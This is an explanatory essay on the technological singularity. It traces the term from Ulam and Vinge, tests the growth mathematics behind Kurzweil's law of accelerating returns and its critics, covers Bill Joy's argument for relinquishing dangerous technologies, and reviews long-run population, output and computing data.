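# The Technological Singularity and the Case for Relinquishing Dangerous Technologies

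## The idea of a singularity and how the dispute over it began

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical change becomes so fast, or is driven so much by greater-than-human intelligence, that human affairs cannot continue as before. Writers who expect it usually place it in the twenty-first century, but they disagree about what would cause it and whether people should welcome it. In an April 2000 essay in the magazine *Wired*, the computer scientist Bill Joy raised the practical question of what to do about it. He accepted much of the forecast and concluded that people should give up some technologies while they still can.

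### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of electronic computing, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to point towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their known form.

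Ulam described the idea in one sentence, without a date or quotation marks, so readers cannot tell whether the word "singularity" was von Neumann's or his own. Ulam (1957) told the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had a deadline and had written the draft "in haste", but that there would still be time for changes.

Von Neumann's published views from the same years suggest what he may have had in mind. In *Can we survive technology?*, published in *Fortune* in June 1955, he described a "rapidly maturing crisis" rooted in geography (von Neumann, 1955). Faster machines had so far done more to widen the area an operation covered than to shorten the time it took, because human reaction times and habits limited its speed. Industry, armies and states had therefore kept expanding, and they were now running out of room on Earth.

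Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, turned the word "singularity" into a name. In an interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his "first in-print fling" at the subject. Later writers cite the talk he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, *Technological Singularity*. In it, Vinge (1993) wrote of "the Singularity" with a capital letter and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

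Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann was thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, the essential feature of the singularity was the creation of minds greater than human ones. Without them there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He listed several ways such minds might arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

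The metaphor comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, a singularity is a point where a graph runs off towards infinity and stops giving useful results. In physics, it is the centre of a black hole, where known laws break down, and Vinge used that image in his *Omni* piece. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) drew on both fields to describe a place where "the rules profoundly change", and added that nothing need become infinite.

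### Three meanings

By the 2000s the word "singularity" had many meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine and thought three groupings dominated: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence (AI), had already described the same three schools, and within each he separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

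One meaning of "singularity", associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is accelerating change. Technology helps to make more technology, so change is faster now than it was five hundred years ago, and it was faster then than five thousand years ago. People underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have already lived through. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, that forecasters can use to predict fairly exact dates for future inventions. Kurzweil calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns.

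An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea, and it comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, in a runaway process. Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also called it the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Sandberg's quotation of the passage ends before this condition. The explosion does not require a smooth trend leading up to it, and progress might be slow until the first such machine is running.

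Vinge used "singularity" to mean a prediction horizon, which Yudkowsky considers the original sense of the word. The core claim is that minds greater than ours would make a future different in kind from anything in human experience. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because a forecaster would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict its next move would have to play as well as it did.

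The strength of Vinge's own claim varied over the years. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted in an Elon University collection of predictions, he called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable". By 2005 he was making a weaker claim that is much easier to defend, that what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) had pressed Vinge on such points in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Hal Finney discussed the common comparison between people facing superhuman minds and insects facing people. He pointed out that insects are quite good at predicting the human behaviour that matters to them. Butterflies keep away from large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches thrive in human company. People might likewise foresee a few simple things about their successors while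 missing nearly everything else. The economist Robin Hanson had tried to focus the debate on one definite claim, but gave up when Vinge restated his position in two sentences. Hanson thought these meant little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had opinions about dates and speeds, but Hanson noted that they were not part of the concept.

Confusing the senses of "singularity" leads to errors. Yudkowsky observes that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong horizon claim, which holds that the future after that point can't be predicted. It also contradicts a strong intelligence explosion, since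 machine designers would have no reason to keep to the pace of human engineers.

### Four kinds of growth

Discussions of acceleration cover very different kinds of growth. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so the doubling time stays constant. In double-exponential growth, the exponent grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, but the quantity is finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth follows a formula that reaches infinity at a finite date.

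| Time t | Linear: t | Exponential: 2^t | Double-exponential: 2^(2^t) | Hyperbolic: 1/(5 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 256 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 | no value |

The hyperbolic column looks the least dramatic for most of its length. It takes two and a half periods to double from 0.2 to 0.4, but each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to five periods, so infinitely many doublings occur before t = 5. If each period is a year, the hyperbola overtakes the double-exponential curve about seven thousandths of a second before t = 5.

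What separates the curves is how strongly the growing thing feeds its own growth. Write X for the stock of knowledge and X′ for the speed at which it grows. Sandberg discusses the equation X′ = gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ measures the feedback. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is less than 1, growth is slower than that, and if φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. (The last column of the table is the case φ = 2 and g = 1, starting from 0.2.)

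Double-exponential growth is close to the border between growth that stays finite and growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. The equation X′ = (1 + log X)X produces double-exponential growth, and its solution always stays finite. Squaring the logarithm gives X′ = (1 + (log X)²)X, whose solution becomes infinite at about t = 1.57. A modest change in the assumed feedback therefore determines whether the formula contains a singularity, and it would be hard to tell from short or noisy data which version is true.

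Few if any people believe that progress will literally become infinite, and Sandberg regrets that some critics dismiss the whole idea because the mathematics looks unphysical. Newton's theory of gravity also yields infinities, and physicists take them as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. In a growth model, an infinity probably means that another kind of growth takes over near the predicted date or that a factor outside the model starts to matter, but the formula alone doesn't show which.

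### The hotel bar

Joy, who was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, came across Kurzweil's version by chance. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he and Kurzweil both spoke at technology writer George Gilder's Telecosm conference. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument he and Searle had begun on a panel. Kurzweil held that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that this could not happen because the robots could not be conscious.

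Joy had heard such talk before and had considered it science fiction. Now he was hearing it from an inventor he respected, who also gave him part of the manuscript of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book described a utopia in which people became nearly immortal by merging with machines. One route to that is uploading, which means transferring or copying a person's mind to a computer, usually by using a computer model of their brain.

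Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from somebody else. According to the passage, if machines come to do everything better than people, then either people will become so dependent on them that switching them off would be suicide, or a small elite will control the machines and have no further use for everyone else. Joy learned only when he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with bombs and maimed a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He took his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of parallel supercomputers, who replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

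Joy was well placed to doubt the hardware forecast, and until 1999 he did, expecting Moore's law to reach physical limits around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics changed his mind, and he came to expect that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He now agreed with Kurzweil about what was likely but disagreed about whether it was desirable. Searle's objection does not settle their dispute. If Searle was right, uploading would not let a person live on, but a machine can do a great deal of damage without being conscious.

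The essay that followed was about what Joy called GNR: genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He feared these technologies mainly because their products might copy themselves. He proposed relinquishment, which means choosing not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it, because it is too dangerous.

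Objections to relinquishment were already in print. In 1955 von Neumann had called banning particular technologies a "pseudosolution" because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. Vinge wrote in 1993 that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got the technology first.

### What kinds of evidence the dispute rests on

Much of the case for a singularity is formal argument, including growth equations like those above. Such arguments show what follows from their premises and make hidden premises explicit, which Sandberg thinks may be more valuable than the predictions. They cannot show that the premises are true. Almost any model with increasing returns will produce explosive growth, so that result alone is weak evidence for a singularity.

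Historical data, such as records of output or computing speed, can show that something sped up in the past, but not that it will keep speeding up. Lists of great turning points are even weaker evidence, because recent events are better documented and feel more dramatic, and a compiler can pick the points that fit. Sandberg adds that such data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because neither has to result from an existing trend.

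A forecast with a date is useful because it can be proved wrong. Vinge's, for instance, will be wrong if there is no singularity by the end of 2030. But a missed date would count more against the timetable than against the possibility of a singularity, and a forecaster can also be right by luck.

Laboratory experiments give the firmest results, but they only show that something works at the size and under the conditions of the test. The arguments about uploading and nanotechnology mostly concern things far larger or more complicated than anything tested in a laboratory. Where no experiment is possible, writers turn to thought experiments. Vinge asks what would happen if a dog's mind ran at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight. This helps to separate speed of thought from quality, but it doesn't show whether anyone can build a mind of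 either sort.

Past attempts at relinquishment, in which scientists and governments tried to hold a technology back, can prove that restraint is possible or show how it failed in a particular case. But there are few such cases, and applying their lessons to a new technology requires further argument. For example, Joy wrote that nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, while for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) "knowledge alone" would be enough. If he was right, success in controlling nuclear weapons would be a poor guide to controlling the technologies he wanted people to give up.

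## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecast on the past record of computing and on the law of accelerating returns, his theory of why technology speeds up and why it should continue to.

### Two feedbacks

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that every evolutionary process speeds up because the methods produced at one stage help to create the next. His main example from biology is DNA, which gave evolution a record of what had worked. The first cells took billions of years to appear, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. He treats technology as a continuation of the same process. In a talk published by Edge, he pointed out that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, but half a century later they set a few high-level parameters and computers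 worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

The other feedback comes from investment. As a technology becomes cheaper and more powerful, people spend more on improving it, and Kurzweil argues in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* that this increases the growth rate itself. Computing grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with revenues of over a trillion dollars by 2005.

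Kurzweil (2020), in *15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near*, says that what grows exponentially is "order", meaning information that fits a purpose, such as survival for a living thing. More data does not always mean more order, and a simple theory may have more order than the two complicated ones it replaces. Order has no unit of measurement, so nobody can check directly that it grows exponentially. In practice, Kurzweil relies on quantities he can measure, chiefly calculations per second per thousand dollars.

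Kurzweil thinks most people miss the acceleration because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives the example of biochemists who in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome. They expected the rest to take a century or longer. If output doubles every year, however, the job ends in the fourteenth year, and about half the work is done in the last twelve months. The real project was planned to take fifteen years and finished slightly early.

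### S-curves and the five paradigms of computing

A single technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as it nears its limits, so its progress follows an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil calls a method of solving a problem a "paradigm". He argues that when one paradigm levels off, another takes over and starts its own S-curve, and that together these curves produce continuing exponential growth.

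Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing. The first was electromechanical calculators, which processed the 1890 United States census. The second was relay machines, which codebreakers used in the Second World War. The third was vacuum tubes, found in the computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, and the fourth was separate transistors, found in the machines used for the first space launches. The fifth is integrated circuits, the only paradigm Moore's law describes. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and named three-dimensional molecular circuits as the sixth paradigm.

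Kurzweil's best illustration is the change from vacuum tubes to transistors. Engineers made tubes smaller and smaller in the 1950s until they could no longer shrink them and keep the vacuum. By about 1960 transistors already had a strong market in portable radios, so computer makers could switch to them.

Whether a series of S-curves adds up to an exponential, though, depends on how much each paradigm improves on the last and how soon it arrives. If each paradigm lasts twenty years and makes computing a hundred times cheaper, five of them make it ten billion times cheaper in a century, at a steady exponential rate. If the first lasts twenty years but each later one lasts twice as long as the one before, the same improvement takes 620 years and growth keeps slowing.

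### What the equations assume

Kurzweil's 2001 essay includes a simple model. V is the power of computing per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He makes two assumptions, which the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, gives in their clearest form:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

In Kurzweil's model, computing power V is proportional to knowledge W (V = c₁W), and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power (dW/dt = c₂V). Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to its own size, which is ordinary exponential growth, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

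To get faster growth he adds N, the amount spent on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). The speed at which knowledge grows now depends on N times V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. The solution has an exponential inside an exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

The 2001 essay misdescribes double exponential growth. Kurzweil raised a constant to a multiple of t, raised the result to another multiple of t, and called this a double exponential. But (2^t)^t equals 2^(t²), which grows more slowly than the double exponential 2^(2^t). At t = 10, the first is 2^100 and the second is 2^1,024. The appendix has the correct form.

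More importantly, Kurzweil's equation doesn't match his explanation of it. He says that people spend more on computing because computers improve, but in the equation spending grows on a fixed schedule regardless of how much they improve. If spending (N) instead rose in proportion to V, as a literal reading of his explanation suggests, then NV would be proportional to W² and the equation would become dW/dt = kW². Its solution grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at t = 1/(kW₀), which is a mathematical singularity.

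In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) had already explored how much depends on such choices. He first assumed that the number of computers and the power of each one both grow with knowledge (W), so that total computing power (V) equals W², and found that knowledge became infinite in a finite time. The same happened when he assumed that each discovery multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W, and even when he weakened this to the exponential of the fourth root of W. Only V = W gave an ordinary exponential. Moravec thought e^W too optimistic, because much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete. He also noticed that a curve heading for infinity can look exponential for a while.

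The table sets all constants to 1.

| Assumption | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each discovery makes the next one harder | dW/dt = √W | W grows as the square of time |
| Computing power is proportional to knowledge | dW/dt = W | Exponential |
| The same, with spending that grows on its own schedule | dW/dt = e^t W | Double-exponential |
| Knowledge has a modest network effect | dW/dt = W + W ln W | Double-exponential |
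| Computing power grows as the square of knowledge | dW/dt = W² | Infinite at a finite date |
| Each discovery multiplies computing power | dW/dt = e^W | Infinite at a finite date |

In the appendix, Kurzweil rejects the infinite cases because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the data fit a double exponential. He prefers the equation with W ln W, which he defends by analogy with the internet. If the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double, so he puts the value of a network with n users at n log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had put it at n². Using Metcalfe's figure instead would send W to infinity.

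Kurzweil's reasons for preferring the finite result are sensible, but they come from physics and past data rather than from the equations, whose result depends on the feedback he assumes.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He derives this figure by assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The total depends on how one counts progress within each decade.

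| Rate used for each decade | 1900–2000 | 2000–2025 | 2000–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate at its end | 20 years | 100 years | 20,460 years |
| The rate at its start | 10 years | 50 years | 10,230 years |
| Continuous growth | 14 years | 67 years | about 14,800 years |

The top right-hand figure is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024). It uses the rate at the end of each decade for the whole decade, so the first decade is calculated at the rate of 2010. Using the rate at the start of each decade, beginning with that of 2000, gives 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 512), exactly half as much. The continuous version is the area under a smooth curve and lies between the two.

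Kurzweil evidently used the most generous count. He also wrote that the world would see a century of progress in 25 years and, in 2005, that the twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress. Both figures match the top row. If the assumption is right, about 15,000 years is the better estimate. His other claim, that the twenty-first century will bring about a thousand times as much change as the twentieth, holds on every count, because ten doublings multiply any amount by 1,024.

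The assumed doubling time affects the total far more than the counting method does. Lengthening it from ten years to twelve cuts the continuous total from about 14,800 years of progress to about 5,600. About half of each total comes from the 2090s, the decade furthest from the available evidence.

The meaning of a "year of progress" is also unclear. Kurzweil measures progress by the rate of paradigm shifts and cites adoption times as evidence. The printing press took about a century to spread, while the World Wide Web took a few years. This shows that new inventions reach people faster than they used to, but not that each one changes as much as printing did. The wording of the claim has also changed. *Kurzweil's Law*, a 2005 talk, equates ninety years of change with "the last 10,000 years". That is a much smaller claim than 10,000 years of progress at today's rate, because progress was very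 slow for most of that period.

### Bess's objection

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that the world would make another twenty years of progress in fourteen years, and then do the same again in seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess keeps halving the interval, to 3.5 years, 1.75 years and so on. By the fifteenth step, less than 28 years from the start, a twentieth century's worth of technological change fits into roughly eight hours. The total never passes 28 years, however many steps one adds, so infinitely many steps fit before 2028.

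Bess is right that this series is absurd, but it does not follow from Kurzweil's law. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, successive portions of progress, each equal to twenty years at the starting rate, take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The first two intervals are close to Kurzweil's fourteen and seven. Later intervals shrink much more slowly than Bess supposes, and the fifteenth lasts about eleven months. A portion would not fit into eight hours until the 2140s. Kurzweil does say that the acceleration itself is growing, which would bring that date forward but would not make the series run to infinity. Replying to the writer Kevin Kelly in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) denied that his metaphor refers to a point of infinity. He meant the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside.

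Bess also compares the acceleration to a nuclear chain reaction. Each splitting atom sets off two more, and the doubling continues until the reaction uses up the fuel or blows it apart. About eighty doublings are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Bess argues that all real exponential processes end in one of these ways. Kurzweil replies that the resources behind technological growth are "relatively unbounded", because they consist mainly of earlier inventions and of human ingenuity in changing markets. He accepts that matter and energy limit computing, but does not expect it to reach that limit this century.

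This argument addresses the worry about fuel better than the worry about the explosion. Kurzweil considers whether war or ethical disputes might stop the process, and compares the disputes to stones in a stream, which the water runs around. The comparison fits a dispute over stem cells, but not a catastrophe caused by the technology itself, which is what Joy feared.

The human mind is another possible limit on accelerating progress. Kurzweil agrees that people as they are could not keep up with the later stages, but says that machine intelligence will continue the trend. The steepest part of his curve therefore depends on machines whose arrival he uses the curve to predict.

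### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a different objection in *Technology Review* in October 2011. In a passage quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they argued that fast hardware does not think without the right software, so the law would have to hold for software as well. Kurzweil had already written that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. The two sides disagreed about how fast the software would come.

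According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the argument allows for three ways of matching human intelligence: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected the understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). Allen and Greaves also did not think that the great shifts in scientific thinking add up to a steady acceleration like Moore's law (extracted in *Existential risk from AI*). Against duplication, they argued by analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight (reported in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*).

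Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay and did not address the book's arguments. One of these arguments is that scientists are professionally pessimistic because they are so immersed in today's difficulties that they forget how much better their tools will be in a few years. Kurzweil pointed out that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and that researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions.

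Kurzweil has also long argued that the brain's design cannot be very complicated, because it comes from the genome. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetition, and he estimates that it compresses to about 23 million, a small fraction of the size of Microsoft Word.

I find neither reply decisive. The genome project, Kurzweil's favourite example of misplaced pessimism, was a repetitive task of known length, but nobody knows how much work it will take to understand the brain.

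The size of the genome is also a poor guide, because short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but people have studied the game for centuries.

The complexity brake would slow anyone who has to understand the brain before building intelligent software, but not engineers who build it some other way. For example, developers trained the neural networks behind today's leading AI systems on large amounts of data without first working out how the brain thinks.

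The brake also fits into Kurzweil's equations, as the case dW/dt = √W in the table above. Knowledge then grows only as the square of time. If spending grows exponentially as well, the equation becomes dW/dt = e^t√W, and knowledge soon grows in proportion to e^(2t), an ordinary exponential. This brake would therefore rule out double-exponential growth but not exponential growth, provided that spending keeps growing exponentially. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks the real brake is stronger. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he argues that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially. He dismisses patent counts, a common measure of progress, because they show how many people work in a field and not how fast it advances.

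### Whether a successor has to arrive

Kurzweil gives several reasons to expect a new paradigm whenever an old one reaches its limits. This has happened four times in computing. As a technology's limits become apparent, companies and governments put more money into alternatives, and by the time its progress levels off, the next technology usually already has a niche market.

These are good reasons to expect a search, but a search can fail. Transistors could replace vacuum tubes because some solids happen to have the right electrical properties. If none did, demand could not have created them. Four successes are also a small sample, and all of them come from computing, the industry where improvement has been most spectacular. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses him of picking out the technologies that fit his law, which he says applies to all technology.

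A successor technology might also come late. If transistors had taken another thirty years to develop, computing would still have entered its next S-curve, but only after a long flat stretch, and any forecast based on the smooth curve would have been wrong by decades.

The equations do not help here because they contain no S-curves. In V = c₁W, the constant c₁ stays the same through every change of hardware, which amounts to assuming that a good enough successor always arrives on time.

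## What long-run measurements say about acceleration

### World population and 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They had fitted it to 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

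N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at t = 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks the date was chosen as a joke, but the formula fitted well, with a typical error of about 7 percent over nearly two thousand years.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that human populations differ because people communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better and grow faster. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, each doubling takes about half of the time left before the date when the population would become infinite. In 1960 that date was 67 years away, so the next doubling was due by about 1994 and the one after that by about 2010.

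| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The real population kept up with the formula for more than thirty years. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 update in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead in 1994. But by then the growth rate had been falling for a quarter of a century. Roodman puts its peak at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, when the formula required only 1.7 percent. Because population had been growing faster than the formula required, it stayed ahead for decades after the growth rate began to fall. The formula required 2.1 percent growth by 1980 and 14 percent by 2020, when the real rate had fallen to about 1 percent.

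The formula's margin of error is too small to explain this gap. Von Foerster and his colleagues said the final date was accurate to within five and a half years, but even with a date of 2032, the formula gives a 2020 population of about 15 billion.

Population growth fell below the curve because birth rates fell. For most of history, better farming led to more people rather than richer people. In the last century or so, women in most of the world began having fewer children as living standards rose, a change known as the demographic transition. *End of the world in 2026?* instead attributes the curve's failure to the formula's lack of any limit on resources. Such a limit would have stopped the growth eventually, but it explains the actual slowdown poorly, because people were becoming better fed as growth slowed. The article also notes that a final date of around 2100, with a slightly different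 exponent, fits reasonably well. Two thousand years of data therefore fix the date much less precisely than the formula's two decimal places suggest.

### From people to output

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained this kind of growth more fully, using population estimates that go back a million years. More people have more ideas, and one person's idea can help everybody. Better technology then feeds more people, who have more ideas. As evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve, Kremer compared populations that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500 the largest of them, in Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and then Tasmania. His theory predicts this order, though there are only a few cases and the regions also differed in their crops and animals.

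Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to the value of everything the world produces. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion, which is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. It ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion. He added random shocks to the growth equation, hoping that this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. But in the fitted model, the chance of avoiding infinite output was 1 in 10⁶⁹, and the median date for reaching it was 2047, give or take 16 years.

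Roodman acknowledges that this tiny probability depends on assuming the equation has the right form. His data are also less independent of the 1960 exercise than they look. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so estimates of world output before then are mainly estimates of population.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing its forecasts with what came next. Compared with these forecasts, output was unusually high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and unusually low in all four figures since 1990. His simple curve ending in 2047 implies growth of about 6 percent a year by 2019, but world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4 percent a year.

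Growth in the richest countries shows even less sign of acceleration. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, observes that output per person there has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. He explains both the earlier acceleration and the recent steadiness with the same theory. If new ideas become harder to find, the population must grow exponentially just to keep technology growing exponentially. Davidson also argues, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, that growth can accelerate only while extra output produces extra people, and the demographic transition broke that link. On this account, past acceleration is no reason to expect an explosion unless something else, such as machines that do research, substitutes for the extra people.

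In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman says present conditions make it reasonable to expect world growth to settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, because population growth should slow or stop by 2100 and poorer countries will have less catching up to do. He contrasts this with the long historical record, in which earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of growth. That record is a good reason not to assume growth must stay steady, but it doesn't show when the next burst would come.

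### Lists of milestones

Kurzweil also measures the pace of change. His 2005 book charts milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, showing how long ago each one happened and how long the next took to arrive. With both scales in powers of ten, the points fall near a straight line. To answer the charge that he had picked events to suit his theory, he plotted fifteen lists by other people, and the pattern was much the same.

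Using many lists of milestones does not remove a bias they share, and such lists include fewer events per century the further back they go. Suppose that one important event happened every year for the last 10,000 years. A compiler includes all ten events from the last decade, but only ten from the rest of the last century, ten from the rest of the last millennium and ten from the nine thousand years before that. From oldest to most recent, the gaps between events on the list are about 900 years, 90 years, nine years and one year. History would seem to be accelerating towards the present, although its pace never changed. A list compiled the same way in 1900 would have shown acceleration towards 1900.

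Some of the acceleration in Kurzweil's charts must be real, because the first animals appeared billions of years after the first cells, but the charts cannot show how much of the rest is real.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled similar lists of milestones himself, rejected Kurzweil's conclusion. He fitted an S-curve to the milestones and put the present near its midpoint, where change is fastest and about to slow. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the milestones alone could not settle the disagreement.

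Jonathan Huebner, a physicist working for the US Navy, argued in 2005 that the rate of innovation per person was already declining. He counted the innovations in a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The resulting rate peaked in 1873 and had been falling ever since. American patents per head peaked a few decades later.

Kurzweil replied that the list was arbitrary, but the same objection applies to his own charts. The futurist John Smart argued that much innovation now happens inside machines and systems, where people compiling histories do not notice it. Huebner divided by world population, which has more than quadrupled since 1873, so his rate could fall by three-quarters without any fall in the number of innovations each year. His figures may show that each person now contributes less, but the world as a whole could still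 be changing at a steady or even rising pace.

### One step up, or a rate that keeps rising

Computing has much better data, because people can measure what a machine does and what it costs. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compiled figures going back to clerks who calculated by hand. He estimated that performance had improved since then by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure.

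Most of this improvement came after growth suddenly sped up around the Second World War. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) found perhaps a tenfold gain in the century before the war, then growth averaging 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, so the doubling time fell from about 30 years to about 19 months.

This is a single step up to a steeper exponential rather than a growth rate that keeps rising. On a chart where each gridline marks a tenfold increase, a single step looks like two straight lines joined at a bend, and a rate that keeps rising looks like a curve that keeps getting steeper. A smooth curve drawn through both halves of Nordhaus's record would bend upwards, as Kurzweil's double exponential does, even if growth had been steady on each side of the war.

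The figures after 1940 are therefore the better test, and they show no clear rise. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) reports that the cost of computing fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014, almost the same as Nordhaus's earlier figure. He presumably means that computing per dollar grew by 53 percent a year, since a 53 percent annual fall in cost would be much steeper than the one on his graph. He thought chips might have improved more slowly in the decade before the paper, with better software and machines working in parallel making up for it.

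### AI systems since 2023

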